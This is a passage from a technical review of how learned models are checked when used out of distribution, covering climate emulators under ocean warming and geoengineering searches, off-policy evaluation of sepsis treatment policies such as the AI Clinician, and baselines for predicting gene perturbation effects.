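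- dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1x₃ + x₁x₂
- dx₂/dt = −0.2x₁ − x₁² − 60x₂ + noise
- dx₃/dt = −0.1x₁ − 40x₃ + noise

In an easier version, where all three variables change at similar speeds, a neural network trained on all of them reproduced both the normal behaviour and the responses to nudges. A linear model got the average response roughly right but predicted no change in the variance, because models of that form cannot predict one.

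Falasca then trained networks on x₁ alone and represented the fast variables as random noise. A network with noise of constant size failed to predict how a nudge changes the variance, because the term x₁x₂ makes the effect of the fast fluctuations depend on x₁. A second network, whose noise varied with x₁, reproduced the distribution of x₁ without nudges well, but its responses to nudges faded too slowly. They came close to the true responses only after Falasca averaged the data over ten time steps and retrained the network. All these networks had ten million time steps of data, so more data would not have solved the problem.

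Real climate records always omit variables. Falasca cites a study in which the emulator ACE2 failed to predict accurately how warming in one part of the ocean changes the planet's energy balance. Falasca's own model is much smaller, with 20 patterns of ocean temperature and one number for the energy balance. Falasca trained it on 600 simulated years with constant carbon dioxide, then gave it the ocean temperatures from a simulation in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, and subtracted the direct effect of the gas. The model predicted a trend in the energy balance of −0.034 watts per square metre per year, compared with −0.043 in the simulation. A model can therefore learn part of a forced response from unforced data, at least if someone chooses its variables for that purpose. But the changes in variance that Falasca's model predicted differed between training runs, so Falasca did not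 report them.

### Eight emulators and a warmer ocean

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight emulators from six research groups. Nearly all learned only from the 1979 to 2014 data in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. The emulators then simulated the atmosphere up to 2024, using observed ocean temperatures and sea ice as inputs. Most matched the average recent climate better than the physics-based model GFDL-CM4, which was not trained on ERA5. They also reproduced the effects of El Niño well.

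Henn and colleagues then made the whole ocean 2 or 4 K warmer (a difference of 1 K equals 1 °C). Physics-based models predict that the air over the ocean warms about as much as the water and that land warms more. The emulators gave very different answers:

| Emulator | Warming in 2015–2024, after the training period | Response to the warmer ocean |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, DLESyM | captured fairly well | close to the physics-based model |
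| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | captured fairly well | warming, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | too weak | too little warming over the ocean, and cooling over land |

A distance score would flag an ocean 4 K warmer than any on record. But the emulators were trained on nearly the same data, so the score would be about equally high for all of them and could not distinguish NeuralGCM from the models that predict cooling over land. Disagreement among the eight emulators would also flag the warmer ocean, but it would not show which of them to trust.

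The held-out decade was more informative. The three emulators that cooled the land were the same three that warmed too little in 2015–2024. cBottle-1.3 had followed the warming closely during its training years, so a check on those years alone would not have revealed its problem. The two ArchesWeather models passed the held-out test but still missed the extra warming over land, so the test is not sufficient. With only eight models, some of the pattern could be coincidence.

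DLESyM's good result may be partly due to how it fills in land values on its map of ocean temperatures. It interpolates between the oceans on either side, so the experiment warmed the filled-in values too. A mask is meant to make the model ignore these values, but does not force it to. Four of the other emulators fill in the land with a constant, which stayed the same when the ocean warmed. This difference cannot explain all the failures, because ACE2.1-ERA5 needs no filled-in values and still cooled the land.

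### The right trend for the wrong reason

Henn and colleagues did not give any of the eight emulators carbon dioxide as an input, because it rises steadily and a model can use it as a clock to learn when particular events happened. But excluding it introduces confounding. Carbon dioxide, aerosols and ozone all changed along with ocean temperature, so a model given only ocean conditions can attribute their effects to the ocean.

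*Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the emulators reproduce the observed cooling of the stratosphere, although they have no information about the carbon dioxide and ozone changes that cause it. They may have learned to link stratospheric cooling to ocean warming instead. An emulator that had learned this link would probably warm the stratosphere under a plan that cools the ocean while carbon dioxide stays high, even though the carbon dioxide would still be cooling it.

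Giving an emulator carbon dioxide as an input can cause the opposite error. Between 1981 and 2014 the air over land warmed by 0.96 K. Physics-based models produce 0.90 K of warming when they include all known influences, and 0.60 K when only the ocean and sea ice change. The earlier emulator ACE2-ERA5 receives both ocean temperature and carbon dioxide, and it reproduces the observed trend. When Baxter and colleagues ran it 37 times with the observed ocean but constant carbon dioxide, the warming over land disappeared. The emulator had learned to produce the warming from carbon dioxide, although most of it comes through the ocean. Comparing its output with the historical record could not have revealed this, because both influences rose together. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) tries to correct the related model, which receives no carbon dioxide, by hiding some variables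 during training so that the model cannot rely on any single one.

In *LUCIE-3D*, Guan, Arcomano and colleagues (2025) trained an emulator with carbon dioxide as an input. Its surface warmed by 0.20 K per decade, almost exactly as in ERA5, and stopped warming when they held carbon dioxide at its 1981 level. They conclude that the model has learned the effect of carbon dioxide and not merely memorised the trend. That conclusion is reasonable for the version that receives no ocean temperatures. But with constant carbon dioxide, a second version warmed by only 0.01 K per decade even though it received 40 years of observed ocean warming, so it fails by Baxter and colleagues' standard.

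LUCIE-3D also had trouble with a warmer ocean. At first it cooled the northern continents, which Guan and colleagues attribute to the constant 270 K that it used over land. Smoothing the values near coasts removed the cooling, but the model still warmed too little when the ocean was 2 or 4 K warmer. Someone using such a model to plan an intervention might badly underestimate what cooling the ocean would do for people on land.

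### A small push in every place at once

Carbon dioxide also affects rainfall within days, long before the ocean warms. It makes the atmosphere lose heat more slowly. Condensing water vapour replaces most of this heat, so less vapour condenses and less rain falls. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a version of ACE could predict this after learning from 40 simulated years in which greenhouse gases never changed. At every six-hour step, a physics-based radiation code calculated the extra heating from a new level of carbon dioxide and added it to ACE's temperatures.

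Quadrupling carbon dioxide heats the lower atmosphere by only about 0.1 K per day, far less than ordinary weather does, so a check on the size of the heating at any one place would have passed it. But the heating occurs nearly everywhere at once, which never happens in the training data. The standard ACE, which combines information from the whole globe to predict rain, did not respond correctly. Mahesh and colleagues then built a version that predicts rain only from the air above a place and its immediate neighbours. Trained on the same data, it matched both the direction and the size of the global change in the physics-based model, though the patterns over land matched less well.

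They could find the fault because ACE had learned from a physics-based model, which they could run again with more carbon dioxide. They recommend a test of this kind before anyone uses an emulator trained on observations to simulate climate change. This is a demanding requirement, but the standard ACE would have failed the test.

### Extreme storms

Extreme weather can be out of distribution without any intervention, because a storm may be stronger than any in the training data. Sun and colleagues (2025) and Zhang and colleagues (2026) found serious shortcomings in AI forecasts of severe tropical cyclones and record-breaking weather. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, point out that much of this evidence comes from models that make a single forecast. They compared the leading physics-based ensemble with three newer models that generate many possible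 forecasts.

For 41 cyclones in 2025, a model called FGN assigned a higher probability to the storm's actual position than the physics-based ensemble did about 90% of the time, and GenCast did so 78% of the time. Both models also placed the strongest winds more accurately. But they underestimated peak winds for much of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. ERA5, their main training data, underestimates peak winds even more, and extra training on more realistic data did not remove the models' bias.

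The cyclones in this comparison only had to reach hurricane strength, so most of them probably resembled storms in the training data. The results therefore don't contradict the earlier failures on unseen extremes. They suggest that a model can be reliable for one property of a storm and unreliable for another, so a single score for how unfamiliar the storm is would be too crude.

### Familiar ingredients in new combinations

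Some emulators predict temperature directly from emissions. Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, tested them on scenarios that were not used to train them or to design the training data. In most of these scenarios, the emissions of each substance stay within the training range, and only the combination is new. Training on the standard scenarios prepares emulators poorly for new combinations, because the emissions of different substances tend to rise and fall together in those scenarios.

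Suppose that warming equals 2C − S, where C is the amount of greenhouse gas and S is the amount of sulphur, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. If S equals C in every record, the recorded warming always equals C, so the formulas 3C − 2S and C + 0·S fit the records as well as the true one. If someone then adds one unit of sulphur without changing the greenhouse gas, the true effect is −1, but the first of these alternatives predicts −2 and the second predicts 0. A range check would pass this plan, as it passed the plan to cut nitrogen but not phosphorus. Like the formula 3C − 2S, the emulator trained on standard scenarios overestimated the cooling effect of sulphur.

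Womack and colleagues try to solve this by designing better training data. They begin with an arbitrary path of emissions, run it through a simple climate model, train an emulator on the result and measure its error on a set of target scenarios. Because every step is differentiable, they can calculate how a change in each year's emissions would affect that error. They adjust the path to reduce the error and repeat. The final path has rapid swings and periods of negative emissions, and looks nothing like a plausible future.

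One such path, designed for all the target scenarios together, reduced the median error by 53% compared with six standard scenarios. That figure is too favourable because many of the test scenarios were also used to design the path. In a fairer test, Womack and colleagues ran the designed paths through a more complex climate model and trained new emulators on its output. On scenarios that the standard emulator was not trained on, training on one designed path reduced the error by 26.8%, and training on two reduced it by 32.6%. But these runs varied only carbon dioxide, so they do not test new combinations. The evidence on combinations comes from the simple model, where the emulator trained on the designed path predicted nearly all the held-out scenarios accurately.

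### A plan to cool a warmed planet

*Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay, 2026) uses a model to search for an intervention and then checks the result in several ways. Its main model, JAX-GCM, is based on physics rather than learned from data, but it is differentiable, so a search can follow its gradient as it would a surrogate's.

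They warm the whole ocean by 4 K and let the search cool it again in five bands, centred at 45°N, 20°N, the equator, 20°S and 45°S. The cooling is strongest at the centre of each band and fades on either side. The goal is to return air temperature over land to what it was before the warming. Let d be the remaining temperature difference at each point on land, aⱼ the cooling at the centre of band j, and aⱼ⁻ its value in the previous period. The search minimises

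(mean of d)² + 0.5 × (variance of d over land) + 0.01 × (mean of aⱼ²) + 0.1 × (mean of (aⱼ − aⱼ⁻)²)

The first two terms measure the failure to restore temperatures, and the last two discourage strong or abruptly changing interventions.

The search works on eight days at a time. It simulates the period, calculates the gradient, adjusts the five amounts of cooling and repeats this 15 times. It then applies the result and moves on to the next eight days. Longer periods would make the gradient unreliable because the atmosphere is chaotic. A gradient computed through a chaotic simulation grows exponentially with time, although the true effect on average temperature does not.

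Land temperatures came close to the target within about ten weeks and stayed there. Over the second year, the plan removed 92.3% of the warming over land, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points across ten runs. The small spread shows that the search is repeatable in this model, but it doesn't measure how wrong the model might be.

The success is also less surprising once we add the bands together. They overlap, so the total cooling at each centre is a little more than the band's own. The last column gives the ocean temperature that results from the average cooling in one such run:

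| Band | Cooling at the centre | Ocean compared with before the warming |
|---|---|---|
| 45°N | 5.4 K | 1.6 K colder |
| 20°N | 3.6 K | 0.2 K colder |
| Equator | 3.2 K | 0.1 K colder |
| 20°S | 3.3 K | 0.1 K warmer |
| 45°S | 3.8 K | 0.1 K warmer |

The plan largely cancels the ocean warming that the researchers imposed. Cooling all five bands by 4 K, which needs no search, brings the average land temperature even closer to the target, but the search improves the geographical pattern, which Dubey and colleagues measure by mean squared error. Compared with no intervention, the plan reduces this error for land temperature by a factor of 27.4, while an equally strong intervention that cools every band by the same amount reduces it by a factor of 20.8.

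### Checking the gradients

Wrong gradients may send a search in the wrong direction, so Dubey and colleagues compared the computed gradients with the effects of trial changes. They raised and lowered the cooling in one band by 1 K, ran the model both times and divided the difference in the objective by 2 K. They did this for all five bands in 16 situations, which gave 80 comparisons for each length of simulation.

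| | 7 days | 14 days | 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between computed and trial gradients | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Typical angle between them | 5° to 6° | 8° to 9° | 41° to 45° |

The size of the trial change affects how reliable the slopes are. With changes of 0.1 K, random differences in the weather were so large compared with the effect that 5 of 79 slopes had the wrong sign. With changes of 1 K, the slopes were much steadier. Any perturbation test in a chaotic system has this practical limit, because a smaller perturbation is closer to the theoretical definition but its effect is harder to measure.

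The check supports the choice of eight-day periods, but a plan could still work when the gradients were noisy. In a run with 30-day periods, the random variation in the gradient exceeded its average in 20 of 24 periods, yet the plan still removed 95% of the warming. With 50-day periods, the plan removed only 46%.

The computed gradients and the trial changes come from the same model, so their agreement is not evidence about the real atmosphere. If JAX-GCM greatly exaggerated the effect of cooling the tropics, both would contain the exaggeration. An emulator that lacks the butterfly effect might even pass the check at 28 days, because small differences grow too slowly in it.

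### Rain, evaporation and humidity

The objective includes only land temperature, so checking other variables can show whether the search met it by making something else worse. When Dubey and colleagues left out the variance term and targeted only the average land temperature, the resulting plan removed 93.2% of the warming, slightly more than with the term included. But the check showed that this plan concentrated the cooling at the equator and dried the tropics, replacing the warmed climate's excess rain there with a shortage of similar size.

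The main plan reduced the error in equatorial rainfall to almost a tenth of that, and it also restored evaporation and humidity. A version with only three bands removed about three quarters of the average warming over land but did not improve the pattern of rainfall at all. Both inferior plans would have seemed fairly successful to anyone who looked only at average temperature.

Inspecting other variables exposed a side effect here, but this check can only expose side effects that the model represents correctly. JAX-GCM is a coarse model with eight vertical levels, so it may leave some out or get them wrong.

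### The same plan in two other models

Dubey and colleagues then applied the plan, without any further adjustment, in two models with learned parts. NeuralGCM combines physics-based equations of motion with a learned treatment of smaller processes such as clouds. LUCIE is a fully learned emulator. The table gives the factor by which each intervention reduced the mean squared error over land during one year, so 1 means no improvement:

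| Model | Temperature, optimised plan | Temperature, 4 K in every band | Rainfall, optimised plan | Rainfall, 4 K in every band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAX-GCM | 25.3 | 16.9 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| NeuralGCM | 21.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| LUCIE | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The optimised plan beat the simple one in every model, which is evidence that its pattern is not just an artefact of JAX-GCM. But the benefits were often much smaller outside JAX-GCM. A factor of 2.3 means the typical temperature error in LUCIE fell by only about a third, compared with 80% in JAX-GCM. The improvement in rainfall was also considerably smaller in both other models.

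The close agreement on temperature between JAX-GCM and NeuralGCM is weaker evidence than it appears, because JAX-GCM takes its equations of motion and the method of solving them from NeuralGCM. The two models could therefore share an error in how winds carry heat from the ocean to the land, and comparing them would not reveal it.

LUCIE is more independent, and its results differ. When Dubey and colleagues repeated the search in each model, cooling was also greatest at 45°N in NeuralGCM, but in LUCIE it was smallest there, at 2.7 K, and greatest at 20°N and 20°S. They suspect that LUCIE is wrong, because its land warms by only 1.8 K when the ocean warms by 4 K, compared with 3.8 and 3.9 K in the other two models. This is plausible given how other fully learned emulators behaved with a warmer ocean. However, the land also warms slightly less than the ocean here in JAX-GCM and NeuralGCM, while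 it warms more than the ocean in the physics-based model in Henn and colleagues' comparison. The size of the land response is therefore uncertain in LUCIE, JAX-GCM and NeuralGCM.

The test is also fairly easy for the emulators. With the plan in place, most of the ocean is close to its original temperature, so the climate is roughly the one they were trained on. Only the comparison run without cooling takes them far outside it. The replay therefore provides little evidence of how they would handle an intervention that leads to a new climate.

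NeuralGCM becomes unstable after about a year, so the comparison could not run longer. Real interventions would last for decades, and a slow drift in the climate might not be visible in the first year.

### Oceans, aerosols and carbon dioxide

The experiment sets the temperature of the ocean directly, which nobody can do in practice. A real programme might spray particles into the stratosphere or brighten clouds over the sea, and the ocean would respond over years or decades. Currents could move the cooling elsewhere, and winds would spread the particles. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that their model includes none of this and describe their work as a demonstration of a method, not a plan for deployment.

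The warming in the experiment is also unrealistic because it comes from the ocean alone, without added carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide reduces rainfall within days even if the ocean does not warm, as in the simulations by Mahesh and colleagues. If carbon dioxide stayed high, returning the ocean to its old temperature would not undo this reduction. The nearly complete recovery of rainfall in JAX-GCM is therefore probably too optimistic. None of the three checks could have detected this, because no run in any of the models included extra carbon dioxide.

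Another approach leaves the aerosols to a physics-based model and uses a learned model only to add local detail. Dong, Hurrell and Barnes (2026), in *Precipitation diffusion downscaling and application to out-of-distribution simulations*, used a learned model to add detail to daily rainfall in the United States. They trained it on simulations of both the past and a much warmer future so it would not have to extrapolate to higher temperatures. Before applying it to simulations with aerosol injection, they tested it on the years 1980 to 2004, where its average rainfall was within 5% of the reference. It then predicted that injection would cut the increase in the heaviest yearly rainfall nearly in half. They had no detailed simulation with aerosols for comparison, so the test measures the model's accuracy in the past climate but not under the intervention.

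## How do the checks perform for medical treatments and gene perturbations?

Climate researchers can test a plan in a physics-based model, but no comparable simulator exists for a sick patient. Researchers who learn a treatment policy from hospital data therefore usually have to evaluate it on the records of patients whose doctors were not following it. Genetic changes are easier to study because laboratories can make many of them and compare the results with a model's predictions.

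### Did comparable patients receive the treatment?

A recommended drug and a patient's condition may both be common in the records, although doctors never gave that drug to patients in that condition. Statisticians call the requirement that they sometimes did overlap, or positivity. Let π_b(a | s) be the probability that doctors choose treatment a for a patient in state s, and π_e(a | s) the probability that the proposed policy chooses it. Overlap means that

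π_b(a | s) > 0 wherever π_e(a | s) > 0

If this holds, researchers can reweight the records to estimate how patients would fare under the policy. Each patient's history gets an importance weight, which multiplies one ratio for every decision:

w = Πₜ π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

The policy's estimated value is the average of w times the outcome over all patients. The weight w is large for a patient who received a treatment that the policy favours but doctors rarely chose, because that patient represents many others.

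Suppose the policy recommends one action at each of ten steps, and doctors chose that action half the time at every step. A patient's history gets zero weight if it differs from the policy at any step. The chance of a full match is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so only about 10 of 10,000 histories count. If three of those ten patients died, the estimated death rate is 30%, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. If doctors had agreed with the policy 90% of the time at each step, about 3,500 histories would match, but at 20% almost certainly none would.

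The effective sample size expresses this as one number:

(Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if a single patient dominates. In the ten-step example it is about 10, so the plan as a whole has almost no support even though each step is familiar.

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The system recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations, with a new decision every four hours. They used records from a Boston hospital to estimate how each combination moves patients between states, ignoring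 transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then searched for the policy with the best expected survival, counting +100 for a survivor and −100 for a death.

On 79,073 admissions to other American intensive-care units, the policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. If we ignore a small discount on later outcomes, these values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. Doctors already use the policy's two treatments, so such a large improvement would be extraordinary.

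Earlier that year, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had explained in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* why such estimates can mislead. Three of the co-authors also helped develop the AI Clinician. The group learned its own sepsis policy from similar Boston records and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, the doctors' treatment matched the policy throughout for only 25 of them. These patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always picks the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 histories.

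One of their estimators ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. It could evaluate that policy using only patients who had received neither treatment, and those patients were less ill to begin with. The learned policies also tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of them had been treated aggressively and many had died, so the algorithm selected an alternative that doctors had rarely or never tried. Searching a learned model often leads to poorly tested choices like this one, which would have withheld treatment from the people who most needed it.

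Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of zero by evaluating a softened policy, which takes the recommended action 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. But softening the policy barely increases the effective sample size. In the ten-step example, the effective sample size rises from about 10 to at most 12, although all 10,000 histories now have a weight above zero.

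The AI Clinician's developers also reported that deaths were lowest when doctors' doses matched the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own policy, but also for random doses and for no treatment. For vasopressors, the three policies' curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends low doses will seem to reduce deaths when doctors' doses match it.

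### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that giving no drugs scored better than the doctors' treatment in most of the developers' 500 models. They also rebuilt the system using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, the rebuilt system recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target.

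Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, made the fair objections that the critics had used a different model and a small part of the data, and that one patient's chart proves little. They agreed that the score for giving no drugs comes only from the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias favours their policy, which gives more vasopressors than doctors do. The higher vasopressor use shows that the policy isn't simply avoiding treatment, but it doesn't show that the patients who happened to receive the recommended doses were otherwise comparable to the rest.

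They also argued that the policy recommended treatments doctors already used. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the recommendation. This is useful evidence about a single decision, but if doctors agree with a policy 5% of the time at each of ten steps, only about one in ten trillion treatment histories will match all ten recommendations.

A model that predicts one step at a time doesn't need complete matches, but its 750 states must capture everything about a patient that affects both treatment and survival. Gottesman and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that such groupings are adequate. They sorted the same patients into 100 states several times, changing only the algorithm's random start, and the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of recommendations.

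Komorowski and colleagues had also checked the model by simulating 2.5 million patient histories. It predicted that 22.47% of patients would die, and 22.5% actually did. But the simulation followed the doctors' own treatment policy, so this accuracy is little evidence of how well the model would predict outcomes under a different policy. The developers emphasised that the system was far from ready to direct treatment.

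### A helpful drug that looks deadly

Confounding can mislead a model even when there is plenty of overlap. Suppose that a drug lowers the risk of death by five percentage points for every patient, and that doctors give it mostly to severe cases:

| | Patients given the drug | Deaths | Patients not given it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Severe | 900 | 405 (45%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
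| All | 1,000 | 410 (41%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

If the records omit severity, a model can use only the bottom row, in which 41% die with the drug and 14% without it. It therefore recommends withholding the drug from everyone and predicts a death rate of 14%. The true rate would be 30%, since 10% of the mild patients and 50% of the severe ones would die. If everyone received the drug, the death rate would be 25%.

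None of the familiarity checks flags the harmful recommendation. Half the patients on record went without the drug, so the recommendation to withhold it is at zero distance from the data. Predictions from models trained on different resamples of the records would typically differ by only one or two percentage points. There is only one decision, so no long sequence of decisions could lead the patient to an unfamiliar state.

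The effective sample size is even more reassuring when severity is missing. It is 1,000, because all 1,000 untreated patients have the same weight. When severity is recorded, the 900 mild untreated patients each have a weight of 1/0.9 and the 100 severe ones 1/0.1. The weighted death rate is then the correct 30%, but the effective sample size falls to 360. Someone who compared the two datasets by effective sample size alone would choose the one that gives the wrong death rate.

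Intensive-care records include many measures of severity, but a doctor at the bedside may notice things that nobody enters. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) adds that if doctors know more than the records contain, a model of their average choices in each state will represent their real behaviour poorly and may undervalue it. Gottesman and colleagues warn that no statistical test of the records can establish that they include every confounder. Researchers have to ask clinicians what information guides their decisions and whether the records contain it.

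### An improvement that vanished

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports a similar problem in the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. The learned policy chose among six combinations of mostly clot-preventing drugs, and the main outcome was disability after three months on a scale from 0 to 6. In one version, which also penalised early deterioration, the policy appeared to beat the doctors by a small but statistically significant 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), equivalent to about 6% of one point on the disability scale.

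It also passed a standard test for hidden confounding, the E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded cause would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. Rhee's approximate E-value was 18.37, which would normally suggest that confounding is an unlikely explanation.

Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from information recorded before treatment, and scored the policy on the difference between actual and predicted disability. When early deterioration was adjusted in the same way, the improvement fell to 0.0025 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. For disability after one year, the improvement fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

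Subtracting a number fixed before treatment should not change the difference between two policies, because it shifts both averages equally. The large change therefore suggests that the apparent effect of the policy came from differences between patients. At three months, the adjusted score also dropped a separate penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, which could explain part of the change. The one-year result is stronger evidence because its score had neither. Rhee estimates that the adjustment could have removed up to 27% of a real benefit, which is too little to account for the fall.

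Overlap was poor in this study even though each patient's treatment involved only two decisions. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 people. Rhee therefore used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the outcomes of a fixed policy. This method doesn't need patients whose treatment histories match the policy, but it relies on the new model's predictions where data are sparse. Taking the policy's value directly from the model used to find it gave estimates 5 to 131 times larger, as expected from the optimiser's curse.

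### From records to trials

In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a steroid treatment policy on past records from one American database and validated it on another. Testing on a second database can reveal that a model has memorised the quirks of one hospital. But if doctors in both databases give more drugs to sicker patients, the same confounding is present in both, and validation can miss it.

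Another recent system, OVISS, recommends when to start the drug vasopressin. The OVISS researchers derived and tested their rule on past records. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* makes a causal claim in its headline, but it also explains that no randomised trial has identified the best time to start the drug. The OVISS result is a good reason to run such a trial, which doctors could do without giving anyone an unfamiliar drug.

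Moving a policy to another part of the hospital raises further problems. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) examined the AI Clinician in emergency departments, where doctors make many of the crucial decisions about sepsis. They were unsure whether the data available there are enough for such a model.

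Two 2026 reviews are cautious about the whole field. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* warns that these methods usually assume there is no unmeasured confounding, which is rarely true, and treats their recommendations as hypotheses. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* reports a lack of studies that follow new patients and show better outcomes. Good scores on old records are therefore weak grounds for changing a patient's treatment.

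### Detectors on intensive-care records

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) tested six detectors on intensive-care records from Amsterdam. The detectors were meant to protect a model that predicts whether a patient about to leave intensive care will die or return within seven days. The study measured how well each detector recognised several groups outside the training data as unfamiliar.

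The best detector was a normalizing flow, a type of deep density model. It separated familiar patients from those on drugs that support blood pressure or the heart with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. For COVID-19 patients, whose disease was new to the data, it scored above 0.90, while three simpler detectors scored above 0.70. These results are much better than those of some density models on photographs. Zadorozhny and colleagues suspect that such models fail on images because neighbouring pixels are so closely related, which is less of a problem in tables of medical measurements.

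However, the experiment tested whether the detectors flag unfamiliar groups, not whether they flag wrong predictions. The model is supposed to identify patients who will die or return to intensive care, but these made up only 4.9% of the dataset, and the researchers warn that a detector may flag patients from such a small group as out-of-distribution.

Checking a patient is also different from checking a proposed treatment. No variable directly recorded ventilator use, so the detectors identified ventilated patients by their other measurements. If a doctor is considering ventilation for a familiar patient, the detector's score is the same whatever the doctor decides, because the measurements have not yet changed. To check the treatment, the detector would need the proposed action as an input. Similarly, the robot filter of Seo and colleagues detected more dangerous states once it included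 the action.

### Predicting the effect of a genetic change

Biologists use learned models to predict how switching a gene on or off changes the activity of thousands of others. Some of these models are foundation models, which learn from data on millions of cells before further training on a particular task. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with very simple rules.

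In one test, the models had to predict what happens when a cell makes more of two genes' products at once. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs. All models trained on the single genes and half the pairs, and predicted the other half. The simplest competitor adds the two separate effects:

predicted activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

For example, if a third gene's activity is 5 normally, 7 with A and 6 with B, the rule predicts 8 with both. The rule uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors than it did. One reason is that pairs rarely depart from the rule. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found clear interactions in 5,035 of 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, or about 4%.

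The deep learning models should have had an advantage in those 4% of cases, since the additive rule cannot predict interactions. But none found these interactions better than a rule that always predicts normal activity. For most measured genes, three foundation models made the same prediction whatever the genetic change, and the predictions of two other models varied far less than they should have. Such models would look stable in a perturbation test, and their agreement with one another would be falsely reassuring.

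Another test used genes that were not altered in the training data. None of the tested deep learning models consistently beat a baseline that always predicted the average result of all the genetic changes in the training data.

### Easy baselines and shared effects

Earlier papers reported better results partly because they compared their models with weaker baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023) tested its model on unseen genes against a baseline that predicts no change, one that uses a gene network, and CPA, an earlier deep learning model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues point out that CPA was not designed for unseen genes.

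Other groups have obtained similar results with simple rules. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports a baseline that outperforms the leading deep learning models. *Systema* (2025) found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods on unseen genetic changes across ten datasets.

An average can score well because many genetic changes have effects in common. Suppose every change raises a certain gene's activity by about 10, and the effect specific to each change is only 1 or 2. Predicting 10 every time gives a small error but is useless for choosing which gene to alter. The averages' success therefore partly reflects how researchers measure accuracy. *Systema* proposes a way to evaluate how well models predict effects beyond the shared ones.

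The choice of measure may also have been unfair to foundation models. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) notes that these models do better on some measures in newer benchmarks, and considers the question open. It recommends choosing a measure to suit the intended use. Someone looking for a drug target may care more about ranking a few strong effects correctly than about the average error over 1,000 genes.

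The data also limit what the comparison can show. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets and did not exclude genetic changes that failed to alter their own target gene. Including these changes probably favours rules that predict no specific effect. More recent work includes stronger competitors, and *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (2026) uses simple baselines designed separately for each task.

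### Which genetic predictions fail?

Some of the distance measures cannot distinguish good predictions from bad ones in these tests. Suppose we describe each experiment by one variable per gene, set to 1 if the researchers altered the gene and 0 if they did not. Every untested pair is then outside the convex hull of the tested combinations. It is also one gene away from its nearest neighbour, because the training data included each gene altered on its own. All the held-out pairs therefore get the same distance score, although the additive rule predicts some much better than others.

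A more useful distance would have to reflect what the genes do. GEARS uses a public catalogue of gene functions to relate unseen genes to those in its training data. It still did not consistently beat the average, so a distance based on the same catalogue might also predict error poorly. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues measured the accuracy of the predictions rather than the quality of any warning score, so their results do not show whether disagreement between models would have identified the failures.

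They did find one sign of where predictions are more reliable. Their most accurate method for unseen genes was a linear model:

Y ≈ G·W·Pᵀ + b

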